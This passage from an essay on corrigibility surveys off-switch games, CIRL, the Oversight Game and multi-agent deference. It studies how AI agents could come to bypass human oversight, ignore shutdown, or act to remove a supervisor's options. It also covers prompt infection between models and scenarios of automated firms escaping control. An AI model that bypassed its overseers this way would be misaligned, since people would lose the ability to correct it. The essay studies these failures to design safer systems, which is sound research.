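| 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

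Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approvals track value. *The Off-Switch Game* gives an example in which both are low. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

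Designers could try to keep an agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also made the convenient assumption that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice turns out to depend on only five statistics.

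### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The off-switch game is a special case of a larger one, in which the robot can learn over many steps what the human wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function, the numerical measure of what that person is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this a game for two, usually abbreviated to CIRL. It consists of

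- a set of world states *S*, and a set of actions for each player;
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, of which the true one, θ, is visible only to the human;
- one reward function, which depends on θ and pays both players the same;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

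At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. The robot receives the same reward as the human but doesn't know what that reward is, so the robot benefits from learning about it and the human benefits from teaching the robot.

This involves coordination because the human's best move depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she chooses her moves. In one example, a human makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human's θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But if she makes two staples and the robot assumes that people simply make what they like best, it will infer only that θ is somewhere below 0.5. It will then make 90 staples, for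 a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, the broader class that includes CIRL. The robot in this model can block or cause its own shutdown, and a safe design has to avoid both.

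### Turning two players into one controller

Standard planning methods assume a single decision-maker, so they do not apply directly to players with different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this with a technique from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) considers any number of controllers with a common objective. Each controller makes private observations and can read a shared memory.

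Nayyar and colleagues then imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared memory. Because it lacks the private observations, the coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to everything the controller might privately know, and the controller applies it. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every team strategy has a corresponding coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who acts over time without seeing the whole state. The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because each controller can work out the prescriptions from the shared memory.

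In their small example, two controllers each see a common bit and a private bit and choose between two actions. Each has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately, with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, so it compares only 32 pairs.

In CIRL the only private information is θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule such as "make two staples if you strongly prefer them, otherwise one of each". The hidden state of the resulting POMDP has |S| × |Θ| possible values, and the robot can act optimally by tracking the current state and its probabilities for θ.

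For this conversion to work, the following must be common to both players:

- the state of the world and both players' past actions;
- the starting probabilities and the rules of the game;
- the plan, since the robot cannot infer θ from the human's action unless it knows which rule she is following.

The general technique also works when controllers keep more information private. They may share their observations late or only in part, as long as they fix the sharing procedure in advance and never forget what they have shared. The three agents in the codebase could still fit this description if each saw the others' edits after a known delay, but not if one of them lost part of the shared record from its context. If the controllers share nothing, the conversion is still valid but doesn't make the problem easier to solve. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), a survey, says that the approach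 covers a subclass of decentralised systems.

One technique reduces both the supervised robot and a team of machines to a problem for a single controller, which is the kind of reduction the formal version requires. It also makes oversight a special case of team coordination, with two controllers and one fact that only one of them knows.

However, the conversion assumes that someone can program both players to follow the plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality" when one player is a person. They leave open how two independent players would reach matching policies. It is much easier to give three coding agents a shared plan than to give their developer a plan to follow. The conversion therefore seems to suit AI–AI coordination better than the human–AI case for which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrowed it.

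The converted problem can also be very large. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 prescriptions for her at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that cuts the computation by an exponential factor and doesn't need a rational human. But the method relies on the human having full information, as she does in CIRL.

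### When each side knows something the other does not

A developer may know which database is live while only the agent knows what its code will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation with a file-deletion example. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

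| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. She does best to allow the code on 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from a request that the code is newer. So an assistant with exactly the human's interests will sometimes bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

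Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the human is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. The human can safely have the final decision if the assistant can report everything it has observed, but that would be hard for an agent that has read thousands of files.

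This makes oversight more like the three-agent case, where each agent also knew only part of what mattered. It removes the one-sided information that made the CIRL conversion manageable.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) ask when an agent should consult a human whose attention is limited. They leave an existing agent unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same moment, the human decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

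| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the agent's incentives, but it means the human can correct the agent only when the agent allows it.

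Their main result concerns Markov potential games. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the players' moves. In a *potential* game, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity, the potential Φ. Each player's payoff is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. If both players keep improving their own payoffs, they both work to increase Φ and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone.

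The theorem covers an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. If the game has a potential Φ and meets what Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden assumption*, a switch that doesn't lower the agent's payoff doesn't lower the human's either. Each player's payoff is Φ plus a remainder. The agent's remainder depends only on the human's policy, so the switch doesn't change it, and Φ cannot have fallen. Under the ask-burden assumption, the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so her payoff doesn't fall.

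An equilibrium is not necessarily safe. If the human always trusts the agent, asking carries a penalty and changes nothing, so the agent does best to act without asking. If the agent never asks, the human gains nothing by overseeing. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore an equilibrium, even next to a hazard. Overman and Bayati prove that a better equilibrium exists when both players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions and oversight, provided that some safe pair of policies exists. It uses the least oversight that safety allows, and neither player can reduce the oversight penalty alone without giving up safety. The players face a coordination problem because they could settle on either equilibrium.

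In Overman and Bayati's gridworld experiment, an agent first learned an efficient route across a 10 × 12 grid. They then put lava in three places on that route and added the oversight layer. A step into lava carried a penalty of 50 for both players, and asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each. When the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw, a random safe move replaced the agent's step, so the human had to recognise danger but didn't have to know the way. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end.

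Overman and Bayati also tried the game on 144 office-style tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model as the players. At risky points, the agent learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the "human" learned to oversee 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. They used software for the human in both experiments and leave tests with real people to future work. That software can so easily replace the human fits the formal version of the thesis, since the mathematics does not distinguish between a person and a program. But the experiments measured coordination between two AI players that learned from the same reward.

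### What the human has to value

The theorem assumes a potential game, and a single step shows how strong that assumption is. Suppose the proposed action is worth A to the agent and B to the human, and the corrected action is worth A′ and B′. If we go around the four cells of the payoff table, changing one player's move at a time, and add up the changes in the moving player's payoff, the total must be zero in a potential game because Φ returns to its starting value. The fixed penalties for asking and overseeing cancel out, so the total is (A − A′) − (B − B′). A potential therefore exists only if the correction changes both players' payoffs by the same amount.

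Suppose an agent gains 5 from a fix that passes the tests by deleting records, the developer loses 8 from it, and stopping is worth 0 to both. Choosing the fix over stopping changes the agent's payoff by 5 and the developer's by −8, so there is no potential function, and the theorem does not apply in the case where the developer most needs oversight.

In the same single step, the ask-burden assumption holds if being asked burdens the human at least as much as asking burdens the agent. This is plausible for a busy reviewer. It fails if the agent is penalized for being slow and skips a question the developer would gladly have answered. It can also fail if she values being asked, perhaps because reviewing changes keeps her familiar with the code or because the law requires her approval.

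Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the theorem trivial, since whatever benefits one then benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a design with different rewards. The human can intervene only by shutting the agent down, each question lowers her reward, and the proposed action is always worth at least as much to her as to the agent. They write that this design also has a potential, but by the calculation above it has one only if the action is worth exactly the same to both. The guarantee holds even without a potential, but only because it is almost the same as the last assumption. If every action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent, any action that benefits the agent benefits her too.

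### Errors, costs and conflicting goals

Critics of these models doubt that real supervisors are rational enough, or that an agent would model them correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers give it a flawed reward function. Wrong probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose the coding agent puts the chance that its fix works at 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and the developer errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.1 and waiting 8.51, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2.8 and waiting 5.08, so waiting is better.

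One reply is to give the agent a richer model of what people might want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model leaves out things the human cares about, and more obedient when its model includes irrelevant factors. Even with those irrelevant factors, it serves the human better than a robot that always obeys. The robot can also check whether its model is incomplete. If it estimates preferences in a standard way, it should nearly always obey the human's first order, so disobeying that order suggests that the model is probably missing something. These measures reduce the risk of overconfidence, but they don't make the supervisor more accurate. If developers cannot judge changes to complex code in real time, as Manheim and Homewood argue, their error rate could easily exceed the 4% at which a fairly confident agent stops deferring.

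*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, including that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that deference in the off-switch game also depends on the human being the robot's only source of information. An agent that could learn as much by testing its fix on a copy of the database might disable the switch, run the test and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where an agent can get its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

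The off-switch game puts no penalty on asking for feedback, and Garber and colleagues note that the main results depend on this. When the agent's probability is 0.95, even an error-free developer adds only 0.4, so a question with a larger penalty isn't worth asking. *The Oversight Game* addresses this by including a penalty for asking, and its players learn to save questions for risky moments. But its experiments use a fixed penalty per question. According to the paper's plain-language summary, a human who gets too many questions stops giving useful responses, which would also lower the value of every later question.

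The assumption of a shared payoff is the hardest to defend. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the human's interests, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem. Dafoe and colleagues' argument that an aligned pair is an edge case of cooperation has the same limitation. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes modifying any given goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate safety rewards, one of which concerns whether the off switch still works. Both make deference part of the agent's goal, so it no longer has to come from uncertainty about what the human wants.

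Overman and Bayati reply that small differences in payoff do limited harm. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, then when the agent gains by switching to playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With the gridworld's discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 400κ. A private difference of 0.1 per step, equal to the penalty for asking one question, would allow a loss of up to 40, close to the penalty of 50 for stepping into lava. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little over long tasks.

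The assumption of a shared payoff can fail among AI agents even when each is aligned with its principal. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent cannot share a payoff if each faithfully serves its principal, because the buyer and seller want different prices.

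## Whether safety with one agent carries over to many

Even agents that share a payoff can become less deferential when they work together. A developer might test three coding agents separately, find that each waits for her approval before a risky change, and conclude that she can safely run all three at once. She would be assuming composition, which means that a property of each member carries over to the group.

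Some properties of individual agents also hold for the group, but others don't. If none of the agents can write to the live database, and none can get that permission for another, then the group cannot write to it either. But if one agent has permission to show the first eight digits of a customer's 16-digit card number and another has permission to show the last eight, together they can reveal the whole number, even though neither can do so alone.

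One such example is enough to show that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe with its human. It does not settle which safety properties carry over from single agents to groups, or under what conditions. Game theorists have worked out part of the answer for corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction or shutdown.

### Two agents and one off switch

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the one-agent off-switch game to groups. Each agent has its own action, and all of them choose simultaneously whether to act, wait for the human or switch themselves off. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, but the agents are unsure what it will be and may disagree about it. The human knows the true payoffs but makes mistakes, mostly between options of similar value. She never errs when the parameter β is zero, and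 her choices approach random ones as β grows.

An agent on its own waits if it is uncertain enough. If its estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ² and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent with a mean above 0.5 acts without asking, and one with a mean below −0.5 switches itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent *individually corrigible* if it would wait when all the others have switched off. Their test for the group uses pure Nash equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random. The group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and if, in every such equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

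In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent believes its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's has a mean value of −0.48. Each cell in the table shows agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's, each calculated from that agent's own beliefs.

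| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are individually corrigible, since each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting when the other is off. But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Both agents acting is the only pure equilibrium, although each expects a higher payoff if both wait.

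If agent 1 waits while agent 2 launches its campaign, the manager can run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. A manager who never erred would choose that only when it was best, but this one makes mistakes, so agent 1 launches its own campaign to remove the option.

The mean of 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, but the example also works with lower means, where each agent alone is more firmly corrigible. This follows from what Agrawal and colleagues call the *marginal contribution principle*. When the other agent acts, an agent waits only if the value its own action *adds* meets the one-agent condition. In agent 1's view, launching its campaign next to campaign 2 adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. If the means are μ and −μ, this has a mean of 0.8μ and a variance of 0.32, so agent 1 acts when μ is above 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.3 for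 agent 2. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium whenever μ is above 0.3, whereas each agent alone would wait for the manager up to 0.5.

### When deference carries over

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility composes when payoffs are additive, meaning that the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's three options, so the agent chooses as it would alone. The proof holds for any number of agents and any beliefs.

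A small departure from additivity can break this. Suppose two fixes to the payments program are worth 0.15 more together than separately, and both agents put the mean value of each fix at 0.4. Either agent alone would wait. But if one acts, the other's fix adds 0.55 on average, which is over the limit, so both acting is an equilibrium. The agents agree about everything here, so the failure doesn't require disagreement.

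At least in this model, waiting can be worse than the alternatives only if the human can err. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agents know all the payoffs and the human never errs, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives, however the agents' actions combine. The same must hold for agents that are uncertain about the payoffs but believe the human never errs, because waiting is at least as good in every case they consider possible, and so also on average.

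Coordination matters when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, and additivity rules out that dependence. The proven guarantee therefore covers groups that have little to coordinate. Three agents that each deferred in testing may still defer when they work on unrelated programs, but may not when they edit the same files.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge rather than robust". They say that their plots for other ways of combining payoffs, which they plan to publish in an extended version, show that emergent failures are the norm. This may be too pessimistic for designers. If both means in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the bonus of 0.15 would bring the added value to 0.45, and both agents would still wait. Nearly additive payoffs are safe for agents well inside the limit, so a developer could compensate for some interaction between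 agents by requiring a wider margin from each.

The definition of a corrigible group is also strict. In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two nations' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each receives 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and the group counts as incorrigible because the second equilibrium exists. But a system gains by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. A credible message between the governments might be enough to get both systems to wait.

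The model allows no such messages. It also assumes a single human in charge, simultaneous moves and fixed beliefs, and Agrawal and colleagues leave the alternatives to future work. The fixed beliefs matter in the advertising example, where each agent knows that the other disagrees but keeps its own belief. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. The example therefore fits agents with different training or instructions better than copies of one AI model.

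### A more optimistic model

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already asked whether a designer could give two agents beliefs that make both of them ask for supervision. Their model is a Bayesian game, in which players are unsure of the payoffs. Each agent can take either of two actions or ask the human to choose between them. The agents share a belief about which of two games they are playing and about how likely the human is to choose well. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the system corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

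When the agents cannot interfere with each other, the results resemble those of the one-agent game. For example, two industrial robots might be unsure which of two resources to process, where the best choice for each doesn't depend on what the other does. The robots are more willing to ask the human when the human is more reliable.

The result changes when the agents think they may be in a harmonic game. In such a game, as in rock-paper-scissors, each player's best move depends on the other's, and no pair of definite choices is stable. For some beliefs, an agent then becomes *more* willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but they still find a range of beliefs in which both agents ask.

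The model assigns questionable payoffs when both agents ask a rational human. Each agent gets its best payoff, 4, but the four outcomes of the harmonic game have payoffs of (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4), so no decision by the human could give both agents 4. A real supervisor of agents with conflicting interests has to give at least one of them less than its best payoff, so the results for this case probably don't carry over to real supervision.

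Dable-Heath and colleagues also model an agent that can consult a human while defending a computer network against an attacker that doesn't know about the human. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, the defender asks whenever it is at all uncertain about the relevant payoffs, however many attackers or possible actions there are. It never gains by asking a human who chooses at random. The researchers expect larger systems to be less corrigible when the human is imperfect, because the agent learns less from the human's answer. Corrigibility also becomes harder to check, since a defender with *n* actions and *m* attackers must satisfy *n* − 1 inequalities with *mn* terms each, and checking them requires predicting the attackers' strategies.

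Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that designers can make agents that stay corrigible in a group. This is compatible with the finding that agents that are corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. Some beliefs keep a pair of agents deferential, but a designer cannot identify them by testing each agent alone. Agrawal and colleagues describe the earlier results as special cases, because the agents in one game have identical beliefs and the attacker in the other is unaware of the human. Both papers analyse ideal players and do not test actual AI systems.

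### Planning without a common view

Groups can also perform badly when every agent has the same goal, the same beliefs about the payoffs and no human to bypass. Suppose two coding agents have to switch their parts of the payments program to a new database. There is a 50% chance that the database is ready, and each agent runs a private check that is right 80% of the time. If both agents switch, the result is worth +10 if the database is ready and −10 if it isn't. If only one switches, the result is worth −10, and if neither does, it is worth 0.

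A single controller that saw both checks would switch when both were positive, for an expected value of 3.0. If two agents cannot compare their checks and each switches whenever its own is positive, they disagree 32% of the time, and the expected value is −0.2. Their best plan has an expected value of 0, which they can get by never switching. The agents share a goal and could agree on any plan in advance, but neither knows the result of the other's check when it decides.

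A single controller that sees only part of the situation can summarise everything it has observed in one belief, a set of probabilities for the possible states, and use that belief to choose its next action. Two controllers with different observations have no such common belief, so each must estimate both the state and what the other has observed and will therefore do.

Suppose two agents each make one of two observations at each step and have two possible actions, and the task lasts five steps. A complete plan for one agent specifies an action for each of 31 possible sequences of observations, so each agent has 2³¹ plans, about two billion. Together they have 2⁶² pairs of plans, more than four quintillion. A lone controller with the same two observations and two actions can avoid comparing whole plans by working backwards through 341 possible histories of observations and actions, picking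 the best action for each one separately. Two agents can't choose their actions one history at a time, because the best action for one depends on what the other does after histories that the first cannot see.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues compared the difficulty of planning for one controller and for two. They considered tasks with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. For a single controller with a partial view, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For two controllers with a shared goal, it is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP-complete problems can't be solved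 in polynomial time. They suspect the same of PSPACE-complete problems but haven't proved it.

Complexity theory limits the formal version of the thesis. A quick, general method for converting two-controller problems into single-controller ones would mean that every NEXP problem is in PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out but few theorists expect. Nayyar and colleagues' imaginary coordinator doesn't provide such a method, since it saves work only to the extent that the controllers share what they see.

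Worst-case results are a weaker guide to practice than they may seem. They describe how difficulty grows with size for the hardest problems of a given kind, and a codebase divided into modules with clear interfaces may be much easier. They also concern finding the best plan, while most teams need one that is good enough. If the agents can tell each other everything they observe, without delay or overhead, they have a common view again and the extra difficulty disappears. A poor plan also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, the two agents that never switch databases do no harm by getting nothing done.

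The result separates problems with one point of view from problems with several, not human–AI oversight from AI–AI coordination. Oversight is the easier kind of problem only when one party sees everything the other sees. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the human and the assistant each know something the other does not, so they are also two controllers without a common view.

### Safeguards built for a user and a model

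The models so far concern whether an agent's willingness to defer survives in a group. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) ask the same question in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* about the safeguards that developers put around language models, such as system prompts, fine-tuning and output filters. They argue that these safeguards assume one model answering one user under stable oversight. When models interact, one model's output becomes another's input, and a message that no filter would block can still change what the receiving model does.

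One of their examples is "prompt infection", in which a model follows an instruction in another model's text and passes it on. Another is data leakage, where every model stays within its own access limits but their combined outputs reveal something protected, as with the two halves of the card number. They also doubt that adding supervising models solves the problem, because a supervisor built like the models it watches may make the same errors.

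The premises have very different kinds of support.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Common safeguards govern one model's response to one input | Broadly describes how these tools work |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe whole | Conceptual, but one example such as the card number proves it |
| Small deviations grow as models reuse one another's output | Plausible mechanism, with a few outside experiments as evidence |
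| Supervising models share the errors of those they supervise | Conceptual, inferred from their common design |
| Past some boundary, a group becomes unstable even if every model in it is aligned | Conceptual and untested |
| The pattern of connections, the opacity of the models' reasoning and the drift between their goals predict where that boundary lies | Conceptual and untested |

Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy of risks "conceptual and preliminary" and leave its validation to later experiments. But they also state without data that the number of risk events grows faster than the number of agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) develops their proposed remedy, which is to build rules and enforcement into the system in which the agents operate. It too is mainly theoretical, although a companion paper applies the idea to AI agents that might learn to collude in a simulated market.

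Some of the listed risks aren't specific to groups. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever it is talking to, appears in the table of risks between models but is just as much a problem with a human user. Prompt infection is similar to a problem with single agents, which can mistake text on a web page for an instruction. Solving that problem for one agent would solve part of it for the group. The argument that safety with one agent doesn't carry over to many is stronger for data leakage, because inspecting a single output could not reveal the fault.

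### Could aligned assistants solve coordination for us?

Suppose the critics of composition are right, and safe agents don't automatically make a safe group. Coordination research might still be unnecessary now if well-behaved AI systems could do it for us later. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES*, label the cases in its grid by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems, so a developer with one agent is *single/single* and two firms with a negotiating agent each are *multi/multi*. The delegation argument is that solving the single/single case would be enough:

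1. Researchers learn to make an AI system do what its own user wants.
2. Such systems become better than people at designing agreements and cooperative AI.
3. Their users want to avoid disastrous conflicts and ask for help.
4. The help comes before anyone has made a choice that they cannot undo.
5. Therefore people can leave the problems of multiple systems to their aligned assistants.

This reverses the reduction that Dafoe and colleagues suggested, because cooperation becomes a task for the aligned pair. It is also a looser reduction, since it identifies who might work on cooperation but doesn't show that the two problems have the same structure.

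The argument came up in a dispute over Critch's March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post imagines companies that hand over management to competing software assistants. Firms that automate less fall behind. The automated firms trade increasingly with one another, people lose the ability to follow or stop them, and the firms eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. The post reaches the same ending in other versions, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do or banks automate instead of being bypassed.

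Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic", because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, and doubts that aligning or shutting down particular systems would stop it. No person or machine in this loop chooses where it leads, so it has feedback but no controller in Leveson's sense. This is another difference between a supervised agent and a group, and a diagram of controllers could easily omit it.

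Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that the assistants in these stories weren't aligned with their owners. If they were, she suggested, people could ask them to design cooperative successors, and even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same. She thought the problem of many agents could plausibly be reduced to the problem of aligning one, but said this needed more research.

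Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, pressed a similar objection. A firm run by an aligned system could compete as hard as any other and still use the proceeds for its shareholders. He thought that the competitive penalty for doing so would be small. By his estimate, an owner who saved 95% of income in an economy that saved 99% would lose about half of their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.)

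Critch answered that the companies' boards would tell the software to stop checking in with them, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none would do so alone. Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and points out that tiny shortfalls accumulate, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison holds only if the shortfalls compound and nobody corrects them, and the two men disagree about whether that would happen.

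Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, defended the third premise. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that aligned advisers would warn them if they were heading for annihilation. He thought reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove most of the risk, and the more important coordination problems were among the humans developing AI before such advisers existed. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out this century.

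*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control failures, in which an agent doesn't follow its principal's preferences, from cooperation failures, in which the agents don't work well together. Kosoy and Christiano could accept this distinction, and Christiano said explicitly that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. They claim that control comes first and makes cooperation easier to achieve.

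### Whether the help would come too late

The fourth premise, about timing, is the most vulnerable. Jesse Clifton, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, joined the exchange with a variant of another of Critch's stories. Two countries delegate military decisions to AI systems that share their governments' goals but bargain badly. The systems advise their governments, in good faith, to commit to automatic retaliation. Something triggers the commitments and starts a war that moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

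Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that incompetent, and expected a capable AI to forecast the danger. Clifton replied that leaders might see their systems excel at other tasks and wrongly assume they were good at this one too. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already built the necessary tests and simulations. On this view, people need to do some research on cooperation to know when they can safely delegate the rest of it.

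The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), by Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, considers how systems that try to do what their overseers want could still cause conflicts that the overseers would reject. The systems might lack the skills to cooperate, or misunderstand the overseers' preferences relevant to cooperation. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) goes further and claims that people cannot safely leave this problem to the AI systems. He thinks the developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that come after them, though he doesn't think the developers are guaranteed to succeed.

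Commitments are the clearest case in which help could come too late. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* studies changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, an agent might adopt a surrogate goal, which is a harmless goal meant to draw threats away from what its principal values. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, an assistant that invented the idea a month after its government had committed to automatic retaliation would be too late to help.

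This objection doesn't apply to every coordination problem. If three coding agents break the payments program, the developer can restore yesterday's version and ask one of them to design a better procedure, so she can safely delegate and learn from failure. That approach isn't safe for two governments with automatic retaliation, because they can't undo a failure. How much coordination research can wait depends on how many of the important cases are as reversible as the broken program, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

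## Feedback loops that amplify error

Restoring yesterday's version of a broken program helps only if the developer notices the damage in time. Until the developer notices, whether the mistake fades or grows depends largely on feedback.

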